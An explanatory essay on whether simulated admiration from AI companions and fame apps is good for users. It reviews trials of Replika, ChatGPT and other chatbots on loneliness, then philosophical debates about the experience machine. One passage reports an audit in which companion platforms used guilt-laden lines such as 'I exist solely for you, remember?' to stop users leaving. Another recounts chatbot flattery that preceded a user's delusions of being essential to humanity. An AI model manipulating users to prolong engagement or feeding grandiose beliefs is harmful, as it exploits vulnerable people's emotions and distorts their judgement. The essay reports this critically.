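### Bonds with people who don't know you exist

People formed one-sided attachments long before chatbots. In 1956 the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl called these parasocial relationships, meaning bonds with a performer or character who doesn't know the person exists. They argued that a radio or television host who chats to the audience as if to a friend can create a feeling of intimacy, but the host controls the exchange and it can never become mutual. One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio show in which a woman spoke to each listener as though he were her lover. Thousands of men wrote to her proposing marriage. Horton and Wohl thought such attachments were usually a harmless addition to a person's social life, and unhealthy only when they replaced it.

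Jaye Derrick, Shira Gabriel and Brooke Tippin later reported a possible benefit in *Parasocial relationships and self-discrepancies* (2008). People with low self-esteem tended to see their favourite celebrity as similar to the person they wanted to be. When prompted to think about that celebrity, they felt closer to this ideal themselves. Thinking about someone they were actually close to didn't help in the same way. The researchers suggested that a celebrity is safe to feel attached to because there is so little risk of rejection.

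An AI companion is also unlikely to reject anyone, so it might offer similar benefits to people with low self-esteem. But Derrick and colleagues' participants were fans who felt better by admiring someone else, whereas the user of a fame simulator is the celebrity. The study therefore supports the idea that an imagined bond can improve how people see themselves, but it offers little evidence about the effect of being admired.

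AI companions also do things that celebrities don't. De Freitas notes that they answer, express sympathy and are always available. In one survey, users of the companion app Replika said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. The essay *AI friends too cheap to meter* observes that a celebrity at least won't pretend to love you back. The Lonesome Gal did pretend, but she said the same thing to everybody and couldn't remember a listener's name, whereas Grok's Ani can respond to what each user tells her.

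### Self-esteem as a gauge

Sociometer theory, which the psychologist Mark Leary and colleagues proposed in the 1990s, is one explanation of why praise matters so much. According to the theory, self-esteem works like a fuel gauge for social acceptance. It rises when other people seem to value someone and falls when they seem likely to reject that person. The drop feels unpleasant, which prompts the person to mend the relationship or find new ones. This fits Anderson and colleagues' finding that people seem to want respect largely because it shows that they belong.

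The theory's prediction about artificial admirers depends on what the gauge responds to. If it responds to people's beliefs about whether others accept them, admirers they know to be artificial should have no effect. The singer's million fans would adore any user, so their adoration isn't evidence that anyone accepts her. One of the experiments by Leary and colleagues supports this version of the theory. They told some participants that they would work alone because their group hadn't picked them, and told others that the choice was random. Exclusion lowered participants' self-esteem only when they thought the group had chosen it.

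But the gauge might also respond to outward signs of acceptance, whatever people believe about them. In a 2004 experiment, Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson had people play a simple computer ball-tossing game in which the other players stopped throwing them the ball. Those left out reported lower self-esteem and less sense of belonging, even when they knew the computer controlled the other players. Fogg and Nass's flattered participants seem to have reacted to outward signs in the same way.

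Both versions may be partly right. People could react at once to a smile or a compliment and correct for its source only when they stop to think, which would explain why an AI label reduces the effect of kind words without removing it. Artificial rejection may also hurt more than artificial acceptance helps. Anderson and Hildreth found this kind of asymmetry when students received ratings they thought came from their groupmates. The ball-tossing game does not show that a million artificial fans would make the singer feel accepted.

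### Has anyone measured felt status?

None of these experiments measured felt status, or how highly people think others regard them. Researchers have measured whether people feel heard, their mood, how they rate themselves and whether they would return. Rathje and colleagues' question about being better than average comes closest, because people answer it by comparing themselves with others. But people can think highly of themselves without feeling admired. The singer might become convinced that she is brilliant and feel even more overlooked, because her Thursday night audience still claps politely and goes back to its drinks.

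In some anecdotes, chatbots make people feel important. *AI friends too cheap to meter* quotes Anthony Tan, who wrote that long sessions with ChatGPT left him feeling "chosen and brilliant" and eventually essential to humanity's survival. Tan developed delusions and went to hospital after his human friends urged him to get help. His case is extreme, so it can't show how an ordinary user feels after an evening of simulated praise.

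The attention in the experiments also differs from what fame simulators sell. Most participants received sympathy or agreement from a single source, and none performed for a simulated crowd or beat a rival for a simulated partner.

Researchers could test felt status by adapting Anderson and Hildreth's experiment with invented ratings. They could tell some participants that the ratings came from people and others that they came from AI characters, then ask everyone how highly they thought other people regarded them. Another group could receive high ratings from AI characters and low ones from people. This group would be closest to the singer's situation, and its answers would show whether the high ratings make up for the low ones or only make them more noticeable.

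## What happens to people who use AI companions for weeks or months?

Talking to an AI companion often makes people feel better for an hour or an evening. Over weeks, it seems to do little to reduce loneliness, and heavy users may end up slightly worse off because they see less of other people. Researchers have mostly studied chatbots that act as friends or partners, so the evidence is more relevant to simulated romance than to simulated fame.

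### Three weeks of Replika

A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a companion, is the most reliable way to measure a companion's effects. The groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the companion. The result also depends on what the other group does instead.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ detectably in loneliness or in social health, a score for how satisfied people are with their friends, family and community. But each group had fewer than 80 people, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The Replika users felt more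 need for company and support than the word-game players after one week and after two (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference had disappeared by the last day.

Self-esteem is the outcome in this trial closest to status. Guingrich and Graziano measured it every week but reported no comparison between the groups, so it is unclear whether using Replika for three weeks raised it. They found that people who started with lower self-esteem tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, but only in one of their two statistical models.

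People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to think it had helped their relationships, but their social health scores were no better than anyone else's. Either the questionnaire failed to measure a real benefit, or people can sincerely credit a companion with improvements that haven't happened.

Replika was not hard to give up. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of its users said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game players. But these people had not sought out a companion, and the trial involved only ten minutes of use a day. Players of the fame game Status averaged an hour and 36 minutes a day in early 2025.

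### A chatbot against a stranger

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025; published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026) reports a harder test, which included a human alternative to the chatbot. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

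UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, and that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. But students expressed less empathy towards Sam than other students did towards their human partners. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter.

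A fellow student can also become a friend. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end. But the human pairs had an advantage because they met briefly in person before they started texting. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. A companion with a good memory might have done better.

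Fortune (2026) describes an experiment from the research network CESifo in which half of 12,365 French adults held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest went about their normal lives. Those who chatted enjoyed the conversations, but their loneliness rose. The rise may have been small, because an experiment with this many people can detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, which few of them would notice.

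In the other study, Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They varied the topic and whether people typed or spoke. Loneliness fell very slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. As Guingrich and Graziano point out, everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so ChatGPT may not have caused these changes. People who used it for longer were slightly lonelier and slightly more dependent on it, but they chose how long to use it, and those who were already lonely may have chosen to use it more.

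De Freitas cites a more encouraging six-week study, in which a companion designed to promote wellness improved students' well-being compared with students who did not get the app. Some of that benefit could have come from having any regular activity. Even so, a companion built to improve its users' lives may work differently from one built to keep them company.

### Do people go on wanting it after they stop liking it?

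People can crave something they no longer much enjoy, as some gamblers do. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this pattern in a trial with the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

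Everyone used the same model, set to one of five levels of warmth. To vary the warmth, the researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim to have feelings and express interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers also varied whether people discussed personal matters or politics.

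On a 100-point scale, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. They had tired of the warm versions a little and grown to like the cold ones. Their attachment grew over the same period. Their weekly ratings of how sad they felt when the conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week overall, and slightly faster with warmer versions. By the end, those with warm versions were about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future.

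So wanting and liking diverged slightly. Sadness at an ending is also an imperfect measure of craving, since people can be sad that something is ending without being dependent on it. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. About 44% did, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to it only once, a month earlier.

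The researchers also sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking had risen or fallen. In 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which they treat as a sign of dependency. But 25% would have shown this pattern if both measures had risen or fallen at random, so the differences between conditions are more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version rather than a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. Among people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, it was about one extra person for every 11.

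This attachment did not measurably improve users' emotional or social health. After a month, people who used warm and cold versions had the same emotional health, to within about 0.05 standard deviations. Their social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, differed by 0.04, too little to distinguish from zero. Emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06, among those who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed politics.

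These findings show a weakness in training models for user satisfaction. Developers often collect ratings after a single conversation, when a warm model has its greatest advantage, so the ratings don't measure how users respond by the twentieth session. Kirk and colleagues found that moderate warmth produced the most enjoyment and also the most attachment. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than that, but models had been getting warmer each year.

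### Giving up AI for two weeks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also reported more contact with people in person (0.18) and more social support (0.10). Their mood and general well-being did not change detectably. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

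This trial studied AI use in general. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of the collected conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. If a tool used for recipes and emails can replace these small contacts, a companion that someone talks to all evening might replace more. But the trial did not test that, and someone who relies on a companion might also have found two weeks without it much harder.

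Other reasons for caution are that the dropout rate was higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%), and that participants knew what they were giving up. The researchers also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded those most attached to it.

### Following users for a year

Trials rarely last longer than a month. Studies that follow people for a year can pick up slower changes, but their participants choose how much they use AI, so it is harder to tell what causes what.

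In a 2026 paper in *Psychological Science*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. 404 Media reports that people who increased their use of chatbots tended to feel slightly more isolated later, and people who became more isolated tended to use chatbots slightly more later. The two effects were about the same size. Folk warned against calling this a spiral, because another change in people's lives might have caused both.

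*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to AI characters, and heard back from 439 of them about 12 months later. Heavier users at the start tended to still be heavier users at the end, and those who were still heavily engaged had lower well-being. This seemed to be mainly because they spent less time with other people. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each standard deviation of that time was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss in well-being of only about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

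That is a very small loss on average, though some people could have had larger losses. The researchers measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. Someone might have turned to Character.AI after their friends moved away. Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using the app.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied what Replika users wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched these users with similar people who used other chatbots, used voice assistants or never posted about AI, and subtracted the change in each comparison group's posts from the change in Replika users' posts. For example, if expressions of loneliness rose by five per thousand posts among Replika users and by two in a comparison group, the estimated effect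 would be three per thousand.

HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 Replika users. They came to write more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups did. They also wrote more about grief and about other people, which the researchers see partly as healthy expression.

Matching can make the groups similar in their past posts, but it can't account for events those posts don't mention, such as a divorce the week before someone joined the forum. People may also write more freely about loneliness once they have found a sympathetic forum. The study is evidence that Replika users' distress tends to increase around the time they join such a forum, but weaker evidence that Replika causes the increase.

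### Who seeks a companion, and what it replaces

Lonely people seek out AI companions, which can make the companions look harmful even if they have no effect. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and a companion app does nothing to change that. If 40% of the lonely people and 10% of everyone else use the app, it will have 160 users, and half of them will be lonely. Only about 14% of non-users will be. Anyone who compared the two groups might wrongly blame the app for the difference.

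*The Rise of AI Companions*, a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, found evidence of this kind of selection. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. Those who did also had lower well-being, but a one-time survey can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of having few friends.

Selection can also make companions look better than they are, because people who found a companion useless have usually deleted it before researchers recruit users. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), 82% of companion users described only positive effects on their lives, compared with 25% of non-users who were asked about such relationships. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but they mostly enrol people who never wanted a companion. If companions help mainly those who choose them, the average effect in these trials will understate the benefit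 to those users.

Unlike selection, displacement is a way for the companion to cause harm. A user loses little if an hour with an AI partner replaces an hour of television, but more if it replaces a phone call to a friend. The experiment in giving up AI offers the best evidence that some displacement occurs, because the people who stopped were chosen at random.

A companion might also make other people seem less appealing. HIIT quotes Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers on the Reddit study, who argues that unlimited support makes human relationships, which are messy and take effort, seem more demanding. If so, the amateur singer might skip the open-mic night even when she has time to go.

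### Why comfort and loneliness can coexist

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week and rate their loneliness before and after each conversation. Loneliness fell by roughly a fifth on average, and participants had underestimated how much the chatbot would help. But the drop shrank slightly over the week. In his later review, De Freitas describes the benefit as relief that does not build up from one session to the next.

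This can be consistent with long-term harm. Suppose that chatting with her fans lowers the singer's loneliness by 5 points out of 100 until she goes to sleep, and that each Thursday she skips raises her usual level by half a point. After ten skipped Thursdays, she starts each evening 5 points lonelier, so a chat only brings her back to her original level. These numbers are invented, but a company that measures satisfaction after each session could miss this kind of harm, because she would still feel better after every chat and rate the app well.

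The two kinds of study also measure different things. Someone can feel comforted tonight and still agree with statements like "No one really knows me well" on the standard loneliness questionnaire. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) found that, among 467 people who used AI socially, those with the deepest companionship felt much more cared for by their AI than those who treated it as a tool, but the two groups differed only slightly in general loneliness. On this evidence, a companion can meet part of the need for affection without making its user feel less cut off from people.

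### When a simulated partner changes

In 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay, and many users found that partners who had been affectionate the day before now refused them. De Freitas and his colleagues studied what users wrote on Reddit before and after the change, and compared it with the reaction when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Both changes angered people, but the Replika posts contained more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of having lost the companion altogether.

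The same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, car or game character, and they expected to mourn only a beloved pet more. They did not expect to be much more disappointed by losing the companion than by the other losses, which suggests that they saw its loss as a bereavement rather than as a product getting worse.

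This grief shows that losing a simulated partner can hurt a great deal, at least for the committed users who post about it. It isn't evidence that the relationship was bad for them, since people also grieve for good marriages. A human partner can leave too, but a company can change thousands of partners in one afternoon, for reasons unrelated to any of the couples. The same is true of simulated fame. If the singer's app shut down, she would lose a million fans at once, and none could follow her elsewhere.

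Some companions also make it harder for users to leave when they want to. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms in which all five used emotional pressure when users tried to end a conversation, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics kept people talking longer. De Freitas argues that the tactics exploit users' urge to look after someone in distress, as well as their own wish for comfort.

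Romantic partners may not be the riskiest kind of AI companion in every respect. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions for signs of behavioural addiction. Users of AI romantic partners often described using them to manage their mood (38%) and sometimes described strong attachment (15%). But signs of disruption to people's lives and relationships were more common with AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). The researchers inferred all this from posts, and people may be less likely to complain about time spent with a romantic partner than with a coach.

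### People with few alternatives

The students in Li's trial were on a campus full of other newcomers who also wanted friends, an unusually good alternative to an AI companion. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, told UBC that companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. Companions should also displace less human contact for isolated people, because they have little of it.

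PsyPost describes a study in which Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo found that talking to Replika can ease college students' loneliness, though students usually have more company available than the people Dunn had in mind. De Freitas also cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. We can't tell from such reports what would have happened otherwise, but if even a few are correct, the lives saved would outweigh a great many small losses of well-being.

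Yuan and colleagues, however, cite a study linking intensive use and frequent self-disclosure to lower well-being, particularly among people who lacked support offline. Guingrich and Graziano looked separately at the 31 most vulnerable Replika users in their trial, those with more mental health conditions, loneliness and neuroticism and less self-esteem and social health. These users reported about as much effect on their social lives as the other 47 did. But with so few people, the researchers could have missed a considerable difference. They also compared only the size of the reported effects, not whether they were good or bad.

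People with few alternatives now may still have more later, as a lonely student would if they found friends next term. A companion that is harmless for someone with no prospect of a partner could harm someone who wrongly believes they have none, because it might stop them from looking. None of these studies separates the two groups, and doing so would be hard because neither the researchers nor the users can be sure who belongs in which.

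Simulated status can harm users even when they could never attain the real thing, because it can displace respect they already have. The singer was never going to have a famous career, but her app can still take the place of the respect she gets from the regulars on Thursday nights.

Some users say their companion led them towards other people. In *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023), one Replika user says that dating a Replika for a while gave them enough confidence to try dating in real life. Another says the app lets some people "experience emotions that we will never be able to experience with other humans".

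## Is a life of simulated admiration good for the person living it?

Simulated admiration can make a life more pleasant, and almost every view of what makes a life good gives pleasure some weight. But most people who want to be admired want somebody to actually admire them, and with simulated status nobody does. Whether an amateur singer is better off with a million artificial fans depends largely on what she gives up for them.

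Studies of mood and loneliness can't settle the question alone. They can show that a user feels better after an evening with her simulated fans, but not whether feeling good is all there is to a good life.

### Three theories of well-being

In philosophy, well-being means whatever is good for a person in itself, not just as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral goodness. Giving to charity may be right, and good for other people, but whether it is good for the giver is a separate question. Theories of well-being usually fall into three groups.

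Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain matter, so they would value an hour of the singer's delight equally whether real or artificial fans caused it. They count pleasure over her whole life, though, so they would still object to the app if it gave her a pleasant evening but left her lonelier for the next month. John Stuart Mill added that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that we can find out which by asking people who have known both. Few people have known both real and simulated fame, so his test would be hard to apply here.

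Desire theorists think a person's life goes well when they get what they want, and that stronger desires count for more. Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that the standard version counts a desire as satisfied only if the thing the person wants really happens, whether or not they feel anything. If the singer wants strangers to love her songs, and someone in another country does, her desire is satisfied even if she never hears about it. Artificial fans don't satisfy that desire, even if they make her happy.

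Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Friendship and knowledge are common examples, and many lists include achievement. Fame needn't be on the list, and if it isn't, the singer loses little by missing it. The app gives her no friends, and she could lose some self-knowledge if the praise convinces her that she sings better than she does.

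### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, by stimulating their brains while they floated in a tank. They would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library. Once inside, they would think it was all really happening. Other people could plug in too, so users would not need to stay outside to look after them. In a 1989 version, people choose whether to plug in for life.

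His argument has three premises:

1. If experiences are all that matters, a machine that gives people better experiences gives them a better life.
2. Most people would refuse to plug in, even if they set aside their duties to others and any doubts about whether the machine works.
3. The best explanation for their refusal is that something besides experience makes a life go well.

If all three are true, hedonism is probably false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that the refusals alone don't prove hedonism false. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't is making a mistake. The argument therefore depends on there being no better explanation for the refusals, and critics have concentrated on this point.

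Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had floated in a tank for years was brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine would limit them to a world no deeper than what people can construct.

The first two reasons have fairly little force against the singer's app, because she really does write and sing her songs, and she can be as brave or as witty as she was before. The third applies more directly, because each of her fans behaves according to a description that somebody wrote.

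In 1989 Nozick added that people desire contact with reality because it is valuable, and that it would be valuable even if they didn't desire it. He was therefore not defending a desire theory. In his view, someone who happily plugged into the experience machine would still be missing something.

### How many people would refuse?

Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and most do. In Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 66 of 79 students (84%) chose reality. But their choice may reflect status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Nozick asks people to give up the life they know, so they could refuse because they value reality or because they dislike change.

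Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life so far in an experience machine, and to choose whether to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 46% chose to stay when he told them nothing about their real life. The figure rose to 87% when he said they were really in a maximum-security prison. When he said they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% stayed, although leaving offered them both reality and luxury.

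De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have, real or not. But he had only 24 students in each group, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%. The philosopher Basil Smith suggested that people might instead stay to avoid losing their family and everyone else they knew, which isn't obviously a bias.

The reversed question is also biased, but toward the machine, which is now the status quo. Weijers tried to avoid bias in either direction by asking students about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, 55% of the students chose the machine.

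That is about 40 points higher than for Nozick's original question, but status quo bias explains only part of the gap. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) attributes 16 points to rewriting the scenario to remove irrelevant worries, 12 to asking people to choose for a stranger, and another 12 to splitting the stranger's life evenly between machine and reality. Only the last change targets status quo bias alone, though choosing for a stranger may weaken the bias too.

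In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people accepted a short version of Nozick's offer of an experience machine, but 53% accepted a pill that would give them pleasant experiences. The pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, so someone who takes it still has a real job and real friends. In this respect, a companion app is more like the pill than the machine.

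Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that the machine offers Boris much more pleasure than reality does, so someone could think that reality matters and still advise him to choose the machine. Rowland rewrote the case so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 people (90%) chose reality.

| Researchers | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
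| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter a machine, short version | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill | 53% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine; real life not described | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine; real life in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine; real life in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, happier in the machine | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |

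Rowland's survey had no option for rating the two lives equally good, the answer a hedonist would want to give. But participants also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference.

A more serious problem is what Weijers calls the freebie. If two lives are equally happy and one is also real, choosing the real one sacrifices no happiness. Even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case reality matters too. Rowland's result therefore shows that people don't think reality is worthless, but not how much they value it. Taken with the original Boris case, it suggests that many people care about reality but would trade it for enough pleasure.

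### Distrust of the machine

Some people refuse because they don't believe the machine would work as promised. By Weijers's count, 34% of those who refused Nozick's offer gave reasons like this, which ignore the rules of the thought experiment. Philosophers seem no better at following the rules. Among those who chose reality in Guido Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople either resisted the rules or imagined things the scenario didn't contain.

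These refusals are poor evidence against hedonism, but they don't account for the result. Even with that 34% dropped from Weijers's sample, about 77% of the remaining students refused.

Distrusting Nozick's experience machine is a mistake, because his thought experiment stipulates that the machine works, but it is reasonable to distrust a real companion app. In 2023, Replika users' AI partners changed overnight, and a hedonist deciding whether to rely on a companion would have to take the risk of such a change into account.

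### The deceived businessman

*Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (Weijers, 2017) retells a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan that is closer to simulated status. Two businessmen die believing that they had a loving wife, adoring children, a successful business and the respect of their community. One of them was right. The other's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner was stealing from the business. He never found out, so the two lives felt exactly the same.

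Most people think the first man had the better life. If they are right, experiences can't be all that matters. This case is closer to the singer's than the tank is, because the deceived man makes real decisions and really goes to work. He mainly lacks the love and respect he thinks he has. Nozick gave a similar example in 1989, of artists whose critics and friends only pretend to admire their work and snicker behind their backs.

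Weijers has several objections to the story of a man surrounded by people who secretly despise him. One is the freebie problem, which is that choosing the honest life requires no sacrifice. Another is that the story is hard to believe, because the man would probably notice that the affection was forced. Readers may also confuse their moral disapproval of the deceivers, who wrong him, with a judgement about how well his life went.

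Hedonists reply more generally that people's reactions reflect how deception usually turns out. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, offers a possible explanation, that gut feelings about a new situation come from a fast, unconscious comparison with past experience. The affairs and betrayals people know about are the ones that came out, generally with miserable results. So even when readers are told that this businessman never finds out, they may still feel that his life is bad because they half expect him to get hurt.

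This is a plausible account of where the feeling might come from, but it is hard to test. Most of Rowland's participants said that reality matters in itself, which counts against the account, though Weijers would answer that people often invent reasons for their gut feelings afterwards. The account also gives little support to real products. If people dislike fake admiration because it usually ends badly, a hedonist should take that dislike seriously when the admiration comes from an app that could shut down next year.

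To avoid these problems, Weijers suggests a kinder deception. Jenny loves talking with her husband, Fred, about their shared atheism. Fred secretly becomes religious but keeps up the conversations to please her, and his new faith makes him a more attentive husband. Jenny never finds out and is happier than she would have been otherwise. Many readers will think she is better off. But Fred really loves her, and only his agreement is fake, so the case shows at most that the benefits of some deception can outweigh its harms, not that a person could do without the love.

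The singer differs from both Jenny and the businessman because she knows her fans are artificial. She is more like a businessman who hires actors to play his family and neighbours, and enjoys their company while knowing they are actors. Nobody has deceived him and he isn't seriously mistaken about his life, but he still isn't loved.

### Wanting to be admired and wanting to feel admired

A person who wants to be admired wants other people to think well of her, while a person who wants to feel admired wants a certain state of mind. She can be admired without feeling it, like a poet who never hears about her devoted readers. She can also feel admired without being admired, much as the deceived businessman felt respected every day.

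Nozick thought that people mostly want the things they care about to be real. He wrote of a man whose happiness rests on false beliefs: "He doesn't take pleasure merely in thinking they are." The man enjoys his wife's faithfulness because he believes it is real, so the feeling can't replace what he wanted. The singer can find out what she wants by imagining that her most devoted human fan turns out to be a bot. If she feels cheated, she wanted a person to admire her.

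She may also want fame as a means to something else. Heathwood gives the example of someone who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good. Anderson and colleagues' research on local status suggested that people want respect largely because it shows that they belong. If the singer wants applause for that reason, applause that doesn't show she belongs does her no good either.

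Some philosophers have proposed a version of the desire theory in which people benefit from believing that they have got what they want. On this view, a user who wants human fans would benefit if she thought her fans were human, but not if she had read in the app's description that they were simulated. This has the awkward consequence that a company could improve its customers' lives by hiding that description.

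Not everyone wants to be admired in fact, though. Someone who opens the fame game Status to spend an evening pretending to be a pop star gets what they wanted, and a desire theorist should count that as a benefit. If all of someone's desires were about their own experiences, the desire theory would have the same implications for them as a theory on which only experiences matter. Even a life in the experience machine would then be good for anyone who wanted nothing else. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the common view that the machine refutes hedonism but does not count against desire theories. The minority who would willingly enter the machine are one reason to doubt that view.

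Weijers raises a different difficulty. If the singer has no reason to want real admirers, it isn't clear why satisfying that arbitrary want should be good for her. If she does have a reason, then the reason is what matters, not the desire itself. A desire theorist can accept that the want is arbitrary and insist that satisfying it is good for her anyway. Anyone who finds that unconvincing needs to explain what value a person's admiration has that a program's lacks.

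### How a companion app differs from the machine

Users of a companion app normally know that their admirers are artificial. Nozick's experience machine removes this knowledge so that it can't spoil the pleasure. The app's users therefore get a weaker pleasure but avoid most of the deception. They may not avoid all of it, because flattery can sway people even when they think a machine wrote it.

The singer can also leave the app, and she chooses each evening whether to open it, even if some companion apps send users pleas to stay. Nozick worried that people in the machine would make no real choices like these. The app also simulates only part of her life. Even the average Status player in early 2025 spent only about a tenth of their waking hours in the game.

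Nozick wrote in 1989 that the experience machine might teach people things or change them in ways that helped in real life, and that its pleasures could be "quite acceptable in limited doses". He objected to spending a whole life there, so his argument doesn't show that an hour of simulated cheering is bad for anybody.

Status does resemble the tank in one way, because each player has a separate universe. Nozick found it distressing that each person in the tank would be alone in a private illusion, and thought a shared illusion would be less objectionable. This separation also limits what we can learn about Status from older virtual worlds. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to users of Second Life who find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. But other people control the characters they meet, so a singer who draws a crowd there has a human audience.

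### If the real thing is out of reach, does the imitation cost anything?

The best case for supplying simulated status is that it displaces nothing. An app can't deprive a singer of fame if she was never going to be famous. It does give her some pleasure, so she seems better off with it. The objection that real fame would be better compares the app with something she can't have.

Much of this is right, and a person doesn't have to be a hedonist to accept it. Nozick asked whether the machine offers the best possible life, and explicitly set aside comparisons with terrible alternatives such as torture. Rowland, who defends the value of reality, thinks someone facing a life of lonely misery could reasonably plug in.

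Survey results support this. Weijers asked 140 Americans whether it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine that simulated better versions of the people they loved, and 42% said yes. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of contact for good. In that group, 68% said yes and about a third still refused. People seem to find reality much less appealing when their family and friends are no longer in it.

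Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) offers an even purer case, in which you are the last person alive and so have no duties to anyone. No real person could admire you, so simulated admirers would replace no one. Refusing them would be hard to justify unless you thought the illusion was bad in itself.

The argument shows that the app can't deprive the singer of fame, but it doesn't follow that the app can't deprive her of anything. Unlike the last person alive, she has the respect of the regulars at the open-mic night, and she could lose it.

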